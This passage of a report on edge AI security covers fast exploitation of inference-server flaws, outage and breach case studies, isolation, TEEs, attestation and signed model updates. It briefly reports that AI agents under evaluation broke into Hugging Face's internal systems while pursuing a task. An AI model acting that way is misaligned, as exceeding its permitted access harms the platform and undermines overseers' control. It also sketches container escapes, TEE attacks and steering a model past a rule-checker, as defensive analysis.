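The best-documented case involves LMDeploy, an inference server for models that handle text and images. A request-forgery flaw let outsiders make the server fetch addresses on its own private network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack on its decoy came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the code-sharing site GitHub published a warning on its main security page. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, looking for cloud passwords, internal databases and administrative functions. Nobody had published code for exploiting the flaw, but the warning was detailed enough for a capable person to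 write some.

How quickly the attack followed disclosure depends on which notice counts as the disclosure. LMDeploy's developers had posted a notice on the project's own page 84 hours before the attack, and the US government's vulnerability database had listed the flaw for about 30 hours. Sysdig leaves out the developers' notice because people rarely see such notices unless they follow the project, but an attacker who did follow it would have had the full 84 hours to prepare. The case also involves only one attacker and one decoy.

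Attackers also quickly targeted flaws in two tools that are not inference servers. Sysdig saw attackers exploit a flaw in marimo, a little-known programming notebook, less than ten hours after it was disclosed. It recorded the first attempts to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after about 20 hours. Attempts came from six addresses within two days, but four of them sent identical messages within minutes of each other and probably belonged to one person. Zenity Labs, which runs a separate set of decoys, also saw attackers use several flaws within a day of publication.

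On this evidence, unpopular software is not much safer. LMDeploy had fewer than 8,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, while llama.cpp has more than 100,000. Sysdig suspects that attackers now use AI to turn written warnings into working attacks. It argues that if a warning names the faulty function or quotes the code, an attacker can simply give the text to a code-writing model.

These times are short compared with normal maintenance schedules. An operator who installs patches on one fixed day a month leaves a new flaw open for about 15 days on average, nearly 30 times as long as the first LMDeploy attacker needed after the main warning. Even a weekly schedule leaves it open for an average of three and a half days. Wiz adds that attackers often work from the fix itself as soon as developers publish it, before the flaw has an official number. The November fix for llama.cpp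 was public for two days before the disclosure, so anyone who compared the old and new code could have found the flaw early.

An operator can gain time by keeping inference servers off the public internet, because an attacker then has to get past something else first. For sites that must accept requests from anyone, Sysdig recommends limiting what the server can contact. LMDeploy's flaw would have been of little use to an attacker on a machine that could reach only its model store and logging system.

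## Incidents in which one fault or break-in reached many sites

Internet scans and decoys show how attackers get into single servers. Evidence of how far one failure can spread comes mainly from reports that companies and regulators publish after large incidents. Of these incidents, Cloudflare's accidental outage of 18 November 2025 is the closest to edge AI, because it involved a faulty input file for a machine-learning model that ran throughout the company's network.

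### A faulty file for Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare delivers web content from more than 300 locations, where it also filters out attacks on its customers' websites. The company estimates that roughly 20% of websites use it, according to the news site Krebs on Security (2025). A model gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers can write rules that block suspected bots.

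The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses as input. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the failure the same day.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a permission setting in the database. The query requested a table's columns without specifying which database to use. This had worked because its results covered only one set of tables. After the change, they also covered a second, underlying set, so the query listed features more than once. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200.

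All requests pass through a program called the core proxy, which reserves memory for up to 200 features. The new version of the proxy detected that the file was over the limit, but it did not handle the resulting error and crashed. Visitors saw an error page instead of the website.

The engineers were introducing the database change gradually, one part of the cluster at a time. This did not limit the damage, because every file went to the whole network, whichever part of the cluster had produced it. With a quarter of the cluster changed, about a quarter of the files would be bad. The network therefore kept failing and recovering. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which uses measurements from outside the network, describes how the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

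Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Failures that come and go are unusual for an internal error, and the company's status page, which runs on somebody else's servers, happened to go down at the same time. The main events were these (all times UTC):

- 11:05: engineers change the database permissions.
- 11:20 or 11:28: the first failures appear. Cloudflare gives the earlier time in its text and the later one in its timeline.
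- 11:31: an automated test detects a problem, and a manual investigation begins a minute later.
- 13:05: engineers move two important internal services to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the impact.
- 13:37: now confident that the feature file is the trigger, they concentrate on restoring an earlier version.
- 14:24: they stop the system from creating and sending out new files.
- 14:30: a good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers.
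- 17:06: all services are working again.

Finding the cause took about two hours, while sending out the good file took six minutes. The machines could still receive files, so the fix went out through the same channel that had spread the fault so quickly.

ThousandEyes saw some websites begin to route their traffic around Cloudflare at about 11:48 rather than wait for it to recover. The social network X did so at about 13:40. Its service became stable again, but the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. That delay would be within the half-second limit for a voice assistant but too long for many industrial machines. Other customers could not switch, because Cloudflare's login page depended on a service that had also failed. Those who did switch lost Cloudflare's filtering. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites had gone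 without it for about eight hours, and that attackers may have noticed.

### The failure that raised no errors

Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on the older proxy, where the same file gave every request a bot score of zero without causing a crash or error messages. The system treated a zero as a sign of a bot, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed no problem.

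This failure resembles what a tampered model would do more closely than the crash does. An attacker who alters a model will usually want it to keep running and return answers in the normal format, so that tools that look for crashes and error codes won't detect the tampering. Cloudflare's automated test detected the newer proxy's errors within minutes of the first ones. If every customer had been on the older proxy, the company might have learned of the problem from complaints.

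Even so, a score of zero for all traffic is easy to spot once somebody looks at the scores. Oesch and colleagues worry more about subtle changes that make a model fail only under specific conditions. Suppose an attacker makes a vision model fail on one more image in every 10,000, raising its error rate from 2% to 2.01%. The operator would need about 8 million images with known correct answers to distinguish that rise from chance with ordinary statistical confidence. Comparing the model file's hash with that of the approved version is far easier, but it doesn't help if the attacker altered the model before the operator approved it.

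### Three failures that spread from central systems

#### Verkada's cameras

Verkada sells security cameras to schools, hospitals and other customers, and its software can search images by clothing colour or face. Oesch and colleagues cite the company's 2021 breach as a case involving AI at the edge. The fullest account of the breach is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), which followed a referral from the consumer regulator, the FTC.

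According to the complaint, an intruder exploited a flaw in Verkada's customer-support server in March 2021 and gained an account with administrator powers. Verkada's staff could view customers' cameras remotely to give technical support, so the intruder could view them too, with access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder accessed thousands of them, including some in psychiatric hospitals and prison cells, and also ran commands on customers' cameras. Verkada learned of the break-in only when a news organisation, alerted by the intruder, asked for comment.

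Verkada says the attackers accessed footage from 97 of its 6,000 customers, and that it restricted their access within two hours of discovering the breach. The government counted cameras instead of customers, and its figures are compatible with Verkada's. The company disagrees with the allegations but accepted a settlement that requires a security programme with outside audits.

Whether the intruder could have replaced the models on the cameras depends on what the commands were allowed to change and on whether the cameras checked signatures. The complaint does not allege that anyone tried. It does describe an earlier break-in, in December 2020, when somebody installed malware on an old server for building firmware and used it to attack other companies. An intruder on a working build server could add malicious code before the company signs the firmware, and every device would then accept it.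 Verkada did not notice the malware for more than two weeks, until Amazon's cloud service flagged it, and its logs were too poor for investigators to tell whether the intruder had taken any data.

#### The KA-SAT satellite modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other parts of Europe. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the network's owner, Viasat, reports that the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a machine that gives staff remote access to a private network. From there they reached the systems used to manage the modems and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Most of the affected modems went offline within about 45 minutes.

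Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used the normal update process or tampered with the modems' firmware. The attackers did not need to, because the modems accepted commands from the management network. Similarly, an attacker who takes over an edge AI fleet's control plane may be able to shut down every site without altering a model or stealing a signing key.

The attack had begun over an hour earlier, when modems or connected equipment in Ukraine flooded the network with traffic and made it hard for other modems to stay online. When staff forced the malicious modems off the network, others took their place. Edge devices can therefore disrupt other devices by overloading a shared network, even if they give an attacker no route to the centre.

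All the disabled modems belonged to one consumer section of the network, which another company ran on Viasat's behalf. Government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly were unaffected, although they used the same satellite. Of the five incidents, this is the best example of a boundary that limited the damage. The harm still extended beyond home internet users. The Stack reports that more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring.

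A factory reset could repair the modems, and some recovered after an over-the-air update. Viasat found it quicker to replace many of the others, and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March, five weeks after the attack.

#### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and starts early in the boot process. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file of rules for recognising a new kind of attack, and the machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike corrected the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). By then the faulty file had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

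The new rules required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that several layers of testing missed the mismatch. In the tests and in the first files that customers received, the rule for the 21st input accepted any value, so the program never had to read it. The tool that checked new files was also written as if the program supplied 21. The July file was the first to require a particular value for the 21st input. When the program tried to read that input, it went past the end of its list and crashed the operating system.

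CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as behavioural rules, separate from the AI models in the same product, which were not at fault. The models ship in full software releases, which undergo extensive tests, including Microsoft's certification programme. CrowdStrike sent the rules out by a faster route because it updates them several times a day, and it had not been releasing them in stages. Cloudflare's feature file was also data sent out quickly to deal with changing threats. A model's weights are data too, and an operator who tests them less carefully than code could repeat the mistake. A digital signature would not have stopped either file, because each came from the company that was supposed to send it.

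CrowdStrike corrected the file in little more than an hour, but repairing the machines took days. A computer that crashes while starting up may be unable to download the correction, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing machines by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the companies in these cases, Hugging Face distributes AI models to the public, and many developers use it much as an edge operator uses a model registry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

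Anyone who had downloaded a model needed to know whether the intruder had altered any files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also verified that its published software packages were clean. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

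Hugging Face's later, longer technical report again found no unauthorised change in the software the company had shipped. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the intruding agents may still have had the access to make one. They were trying to solve an evaluation task, and altering other people's models would not obviously have helped them. The absence of tampering is therefore weak evidence of how well the platform would withstand someone who wanted to plant a backdoor.

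### How the five incidents compare

| | First fault or entry | Shared component | Time to spread | Number affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkada, 2021 | Flaw in a support server | Administrator account with access to customers' cameras | Not stated; the intruder explored for hours | Over 150,000 cameras within reach, thousands opened | Access curtailed within two hours of discovery |
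| KA-SAT, 2022 | Misconfigured remote-access appliance | Network for managing modems | About 45 minutes for most modems | Tens of thousands of modems | Network stable within days; replacements still going out after five weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Rules that required one input too many | Channel for sending out detection rules | At most 78 minutes | 8.5 million Windows devices | About 99% back online after ten days |
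| Cloudflare, 2025 | Database permission change | Feature file and the system that distributes it | First failures 15 to 23 minutes after the change | Most of the core traffic on its network | Three hours for most traffic, under six for everything |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Break-in to internal systems | Platform for distributing models | Four days | Several internal clusters; no public model known to be altered | Compromised machines rebuilt within a week of the first entry |

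The speed of recovery depended heavily on whether the affected machines could still receive instructions. Cloudflare could send a good file to its whole network in minutes. In the CrowdStrike and Viasat incidents, machines had crashed or lost their connection, and somebody often had to attend to each one. Such repairs would be especially slow for an edge operator with hundreds of unstaffed sites. After their outages, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike began changing how they check or release the files they send out.

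All five failures started in central systems or in the services that gave access to them. None is a confirmed case of an attacker capturing one edge device and using it to reach the control plane. In terms of the earlier probability model, the incidents show that a shared component can fail directly and that the failure can then reach nearly everything attached to it. They provide no estimate of *r*, the chance that a compromised site opens a route to the centre. They also cannot show how common large failures are, because small, well-contained break-ins, such as a thief opening one camera and getting nothing beyond it, rarely lead to long public reports.

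### Whether anyone has harmed a region by altering a model

There is no evidence in any of these incidents that an attacker altered a model and harmed the people who relied on it. Cloudflare's case involved a model but no attacker. The Verkada intruder misused the cameras and their search functions, and the complaint describes no change to the models. Oesch and colleagues cite Verkada when they explain why edge AI needs protection, but they present hidden changes to a fleet's models as a threat and give no real-world example. The malicious model files that a researcher found on Hugging Face in 2026 were different because they were mainly meant to install ordinary malware on individual computers.

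The lack of a reported case is some evidence that conspicuous attacks of this kind are not frequent. A tampered model that blocked most of a region's web traffic would attract attention as quickly as Cloudflare's outage did. Attackers have also had simpler ways to do harm. KA-SAT's attackers could cut off customers by erasing data on their modems, and Verkada's intruder could watch people through the cameras without changing how the software recognised them.

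Operators may not notice subtle attacks. Verkada missed two break-ins until outsiders pointed them out, and the first left too few records for a full investigation. Cloudflare's engineers spent part of their outage looking for an attacker who did not exist, which suggests that an operator could also make the opposite mistake and treat deliberate tampering as an ordinary software fault. If a tampered model gives wrong answers only occasionally, its owner may blame the model's limits and retrain it, erasing the evidence.

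Telecom companies' AI sites have also offered few opportunities for such an attack, because most were still planned or newly opened in 2026. If 30 separate fleets ran for a year with no reported attack through an altered model, the yearly risk per fleet could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, even if operators detected and reported every attack. If they detected and reported only one in ten, the risk could be as high as 95%.

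## Isolation and attestation under test

An operator can lower *r*, the chance that a compromised site lets an attacker reach a shared component, by isolating the software that outsiders can reach from the keys and connections that matter to other sites. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an inference server starts inside one program, and each barrier that holds keeps them away from the rest of the machine. With attestation, a machine's hardware produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded, so the centre can refuse to send models or keys to a machine that has loaded the wrong software.

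### Six kinds of barrier

| Barrier | What it keeps apart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Programs running under one operating system | Programs must exchange data as messages, which need checks of their own |
| Container | Groups of programs that share the core of one operating system (the kernel) but see separate files and networks | Little speed, but access to a GPU needs helper software with full privileges |
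| Virtual machine | Whole operating systems on one physical machine | Memory: ten virtual machines that each need 2 gigabytes for an operating system use 20 before any model loads |
| GPU partition | Different customers' work on one GPU | Fixed slices: an 80-gigabyte GPU split seven ways gives each customer about 10, too little for eight billion 16-bit weights |
| Network segment | Machines that have no need to connect | Detours: if two neighbouring sites may connect only through a hub 500 kilometres away, the detour takes about 5 milliseconds each way |
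| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Selected code and data from the machine's own operating system and administrators | Very little secure memory on small devices; a few per cent of speed on the newest server GPUs |

All six have failed, in the laboratory or in practice. Processes are the thinnest barrier. Processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early, and a wrong guess can leave traces of data that a program should not see. In September 2026, the research group VUSec disclosed an attack of this kind on Intel, AMD and Arm chips. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attack targets compilers that translate code while it runs. Web browsers, language runtimes and the operating-system kernel contain such compilers.

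#### Escapes from containers

Containers matter more for edge AI because its software is usually packaged in them, and the program that connects a container to the GPU runs partly outside the container. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in that program, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper on the host machine with full administrator privileges. The helper inherited settings from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. One standard Linux setting names a library that a program must load first, and the helper looked for that library among the container's own files. An attacker therefore needed only a three-line image recipe that specified a base system, the setting and a malicious library. The helper loaded the library and ran the attacker's code as administrator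 of the host.

Wiz's researchers reported the flaw at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the working exploit two days later. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation as of 18 July, according to the vulnerability record at MITRE.

It was one of several such flaws. *CVE-2025-23267* (liyajie, 2025) announced another from the same month, in which a crafted image misdirects a different helper in the toolkit. Wiz had earlier found a way round the fix for a 2024 escape flaw (The Hacker News, 2025). *Bulkhead* (2026) blames the plugin design more generally, because outside developers may overlook the checks that keep a container isolated. It argues that complete protection would require redesigning container isolation in the kernel.

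To use these flaws, an attacker has to get a malicious image onto the machine. An operator that runs only its own images is exposed mainly through its suppliers, but one that rents out GPUs may routinely run strangers' images. Wiz advises adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. According to *ClawLess* (2026), however, the virtual machine's hardware boundary makes it harder for the guest system to work with its host, and setting it up requires high privileges.

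Virtual machines can leak too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examined the software module that manages protected virtual machines on Intel chips. A malicious virtual machine could read the module's memory one bit at a time by exploiting speculative execution, in which the processor guesses which instructions it will need and runs them early. This is slow, but an attacker can sometimes break a cryptographic key after reading only part of it.

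#### Leaks between GPU partitions

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found a leak between partitions of NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU. The module counts the GPU's reads of each block of CPU memory and, after 256 reads, moves the block into the GPU's own memory, which is faster. All partitions share one pool of counters, which runs out at about 360 to 380 blocks. If a program in one partition uses up the counters, a program in another can tell because its own block does not move when it should.

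Two cooperating programs could send about 8,500 bits per second this way. At that speed, sending out a 4-gigabyte model would take 44 days, but a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds. A second leak, through the driver that all partitions share, needed no cooperation from the victim. It let a spy program identify a neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens were being processed, to within about five on average.

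NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share the module's high-speed link. The researchers reply that the attack does not need a shared link. The attack depends on the GH200's memory design, so it may not work on other GPUs.

Network segmentation tends to fail because of configuration mistakes. In the KA-SAT attack, the attackers got into the management network through one misconfigured appliance, although the boundary around the government customers held.

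### Fitting a model into a TEE

Ordinary isolation on a single machine depends on the operator being able to trust whoever controls the host. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to work without that trust, which makes them attractive for machines in shops and street cabinets. The usual TEE on phones and small devices is Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a "normal world" for the operating system and applications and a small "secure world". On servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines from the host.

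An edge site with recent server GPUs can protect a whole model with modest overhead. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that the protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs adds less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries and close to none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting transfers between CPU and GPU, so it is probably highest for the short requests and small models typical of edge sites.

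Cheaper hardware lacks this mode. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *TEESlice* that an H100, a Hopper GPU, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while an unprotected consumer GPU cost less than $2,000. Running the whole model in a TEE without a protected GPU can make it 50 times slower, so designers have tried to protect only part of the model.

#### Choosing which layers to hide

*DarkneTZ* (2020) places selected layers in TrustZone and leaves the rest in the normal world. It protects the last layers in particular because they are more likely to reveal private information about the training data. This reduces the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's record was in that data. Anyone who controls the operating system can still read the other layers.

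Li and colleagues showed that those other layers can help an attacker copy the model. Companies often build a private model by further training a public one, which the attacker can also download. The public model and the exposed layers together supply most of what the attacker needs to build a working copy with few queries to the device. Li and colleagues reviewed partition designs published between 2018 and 2023, sorted them into five types by which part of the model they hide, and attacked one example of each.

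Copies stolen from the partitioned models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made by an attacker who saw only the model's answers. For an unprotected model, the figure was 4.57, so the weakest designs added almost no protection. For example, if the answers-only attacker's copy were right 15% of the time, copies of the partitioned models would be right 58% to 68% of the time, and a copy of the unprotected model 69%.

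Training a public model further on private data spreads private information through the whole model, so that information can't be cleanly separated afterward. TEESlice therefore separates the private part before training. It keeps the public model unchanged on the GPU, adds small private pieces, trains only those on the private data, and then shrinks them as far as it can without reducing accuracy. The pieces run in the trusted execution environment (TEE), so an attacker who reads the GPU's memory finds a model that was already public. Li and colleagues report that this protects the model as well as hiding all of it would, with about a tenth of the computation and no detectable loss of accuracy.

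The tests did not cover side-channel attacks, and running time may not fall as much as computation does. Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a model into public and private parts causes severe delays, because each part depends on the other's results and the two cannot run in parallel. Their alternative, SPOILER, searches for a private part that can run separately.

#### Checking an accelerator without trusting it

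Slalom, a design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, keeps the TEE small by sending the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The TEE disguises the input first and checks the answer afterwards. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights are

*W* = [2, 1; −1, 3]

and an input *x* = (3, 2). The correct output, *xW*, is (4, 9).

1. The TEE adds a random mask, say *r* = (5, −4), and sends the GPU *x* + *r* = (8, −2). The GPU never sees the real input.
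2. The GPU multiplies by *W* and returns (18, 2).
3. The TEE has already calculated *rW* = (14, −7). It subtracts this and gets (4, 9).
4. To check the result, the TEE uses a secret random vector, say *s* = (1, 2), for which it has already calculated *Ws* = (4, 5). The output times *s* is 4 + 18 = 22, and the input times *Ws* is 12 + 10 = 22, so the TEE accepts the answer. If the GPU had returned (18, 3), the first product would have been 24.

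For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes about 2,000 multiplications, while the layer itself takes a million. (The real system uses whole numbers within a fixed range so that masked values look random.) But the GPU needs *W* to compute the layer, so whoever controls the GPU can copy the weights. Slalom therefore suits a hospital that runs a public model on private scans, but as Oesch and colleagues point out, it does not help a company that needs to keep its model secret.

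#### A design for microcontrollers

The smallest edge devices have hardly any room for a protected model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a 76-kilobyte image classifier and a development board with only 64 kilobytes of secure memory. The researchers also worried that if the software that runs the model were in the secure world, a bug in it could expose the device's keys and update code, which are also kept there.

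VECODI therefore creates a third area in ordinary memory. The secure world locks the operating system out of this area while the model runs, but code in the area has no power over the secure world. This design cut the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. Inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds instead of 1,160.93, an overhead of 0.07%. The model's owner can also limit the number of inferences, which makes it harder to copy the model by collecting its answers. In tests, the board blocked attempts to read the protected memory, replay an old request and exceed the inference limit.

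Signing a proof of each result takes another 230 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues exclude this from the 0.07% figure because their comparison system would also have to sign its answers, but each answer takes about 20% longer than on a device that signs nothing. They also hid only the last three layers, a type of partition that Li and colleagues broke. VECODI would work with a better partition. Side-channel and fault attacks are outside its scope.

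Onnx2TEE, a 2026 tool from the Oak Ridge group, automates the slow work of choosing a partition by hand for models in the widely used ONNX format. It analyses how a model's operations connect, then places the sensitive ones in the TEE while trying to keep delay low. Oesch and colleagues, some of whom built the tool, give no overhead figures for it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) takes a different approach to buggy inference code, running the model inside TrustZone as WebAssembly, a program format that confines code to a sandbox. Its proof of concept runs a model that recognises handwritten digits.

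### Attacks on TEE hardware

Memory encryption in server TEEs hides data from anyone who probes the memory chips, but it does not show whether the data are current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this gap with a small circuit board on the connection between processor and memory. When the processor writes new data, the board introduces an error and suppresses the resulting alarm. The memory discards the write, and the processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. The attack works against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and on TDX the researchers also used it to forge attestation reports. An attacker can install the board in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed, so it causes no slowdown that would reveal the attack.

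TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, reads memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could run unprotected AI workloads that appeared to use NVIDIA's protected GPU mode. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says that the attacker must also compromise the operating-system kernel and that the attack takes three minutes.

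Other recent attacks on AMD's system need no physical access, only control of the host's software:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret from which an older generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys.
- *Mior* (2026) redirected the security processor's memory traffic during start-up, so that important protections were never set up. A malicious host could then read and change protected memory, or forge valid reports.
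- *SKYFALL*, from November 2026, recovered data from protected virtual machines through traces in the processor's cache.

These attacks matter more at the edge than in a data centre, because an attacker can more easily get three minutes alone with a server in an unstaffed exchange than in a guarded building. The software attacks start from administrator rights on the host, which an intruder who has escaped from a container already has. TEEs still stop the many attackers who have neither the skill for these attacks nor an unpatched machine to target, but an operator should not assume that secrets on a stolen server are safe.

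### How attestation controls access to the model

Attestation lets an operator send out an encrypted model and withhold the key until a machine has shown that it is in an approved state. It usually works like this:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each stage of its software computes a hash of the next stage before running it. The hardware records the hashes.
2. **Signed report.** The operator's verifier sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number together with the hashes, using a key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.
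3. **Comparison with policy.** The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.
4. **Key release.** If they match, the verifier sends the model's decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. **Expiry and renewal.** The approval lapses after a set time, and the machine has to produce a new report.

More than one party can make these checks. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a customer with private data and another company with a private add-on to a language model each verify the same protected machine separately. The customer then sends its data, and the company sends the key to its add-on.

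The second and fourth steps have both failed. An attacker who has extracted one attestation key, as TEE.fail did, can sign a false report from any computer. If the verifier accepts every genuine chip, the attacker can extract the key from a server they bought. An operator can prevent this by accepting only the chips it has installed. The attacker would then have to break into one of the operator's own machines.

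The encrypted connection can also lead to the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could make a client verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. None of the seven ways they tested of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. In an edge fleet where all sites use the same model key, one diverted connection could expose the model at every site.

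The length of the approval is a compromise between security and availability. If it lasts 24 hours, an intruder who arrives at a random moment has 12 hours on average before the next check. Hourly renewal cuts this to 30 minutes, but a site may then have to stop within an hour of losing its connection, and the whole fleet may have to stop if the verifier breaks down. The verifier is also a shared component, and an attacker who controls it can approve any machine.

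### Why a correct measurement proves little about a later answer

An attestation report describes the machine at the moment of measurement. An intruder can exploit a running program an hour later without changing any of the files hashed at start-up. The report may also be incomplete, since Oesch and colleagues note that measuring the CPU shows nothing about the attached accelerator. Even if the approved model is on the disk, another program could load a different model or return a made-up answer.

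Proof of execution addresses this gap, and VECODI includes a version of it. The request carries a one-time number and names the function to run. The secure world starts that function, stops it if anything interferes, and signs a statement that covers the code, the model, the settings and the output. A verifier can then confirm that the output came from that model on that device without needing the camera image, which may be private.

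For a factory that shuts down a machine when a sensor's model reports a fault, this proof is much better evidence than a morning hash check, but it cannot show that the model's answer is right. Someone can still hold an altered picture in front of the camera, and an approved model with a backdoor will still produce a valid proof.

### Rules outside the model

In September 2026, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* combined these techniques into one pattern. It uses attestation to check the machine, and provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built, to check the model and the other files that shape its behaviour. Microsoft requires both before a machine receives weights, keys or data, because an approved machine can load a poisoned file, and a genuine file can end up on a compromised machine. Each approval is temporary and expires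 when new evidence no longer matches the approved state.

The third part assumes that attackers will sometimes succeed in steering the model. A fixed rule-checker, separate from the model, decides whether to carry out the model's requests. It holds the credentials, allows only listed actions, and restricts their details and frequency. For the telephone model that books appointments, the checker might allow up to 20 bookings an hour for one shop and block all access to the customer list. A caller who talks the model into requesting that list would not receive it, because the checker does not interpret language and so cannot be persuaded.

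The same caller could still fill the diary with 20 false bookings an hour. Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action is not always safe and recommends independent approval or a physical safeguard for dangerous or irreversible actions. The checker is also less useful for a model that only labels images, because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one. Microsoft sells security and confidential-computing products that fit this pattern, and its article includes no measurements of how well the pattern works.

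### How far isolation lowers *r*

In the earlier example of 200 sites, *p* was 1% and *r* was 5%, which gave a 9.5% chance of a fleet-wide compromise in a year. If a virtual machine around the inference server stops four out of five intruders who would otherwise have got through, *r* falls to 1% and the fleet-wide chance falls to about 2%, which is still twice the risk of the central service.

Nobody has measured the "four out of five" figure. The container flaws suggest that a barrier stops nearly everyone until somebody finds a flaw, and then almost nobody until the operator installs the fix. If the operator patches monthly, the average delay is 15 days, so two disclosures in a year, roughly what the NVIDIA toolkit had in 2025, leave the barrier open 8% of the time. If a second barrier had the same record and unrelated flaws, both would be open at once less than 1% of the time, which is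 the best argument for putting a virtual machine around a container.

Isolation works only if nothing valuable is inside the innermost barrier. If the inference server holds a password that can change the model registry, an intruder on that server can use it without escaping. The attackers on Wiz's decoys took keys from a gateway's memory. So the permissions each site holds, and what the control plane will accept from it, set a lower limit on *r* that isolation at the site cannot reduce.

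A TEE lowers *r* for the secrecy of the weights from nearly 1, but how far depends on the attacker. It can stop an intruder who controls only the operating system, but it gives much less protection against someone with a stolen server and $1,000 of equipment.

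## How signed model updates work and what they leave open

An update channel puts new files on hundreds of machines at once, so barriers inside each site do little to contain a malicious model that arrives through it. Each site automatically checks a new file's digital signature, and a few facts that the signature covers, to determine whether to load it. These checks reliably stop an outsider from altering a model on its way to a site. They offer less protection against someone who has stolen the right key, and none against a bad model that the operator has approved.

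### One update, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to replace the telephone model at 200 sites with version 42. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, list what such an update needs. The document, also called RFC 9124, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It deals with firmware for small devices, but the same steps work for a model:

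1. The operator computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, a short file that describes the release. The manifest also gives each file's size, a sequence number (here 42), the class of device that can run the model and, optionally, an expiry date. The size prevents an attacker from sending endless data until a device's storage is full.
3. The operator signs the manifest. This one signature protects all the files, because it covers all their hashes.
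4. The manifest and files travel to the sites by any convenient route, even on a USB stick. The servers along the way hold no signing keys, so an intruder on one of them can block an update but cannot forge one.
5. Each site checks the signature, the sequence number and the device class. It then downloads the files, compares them with the manifest and installs them.
6. The site checks the hashes again whenever it loads the model, in case someone has altered the files on its disk. At 500 megabytes per second, this takes eight seconds for a 4-gigabyte model.
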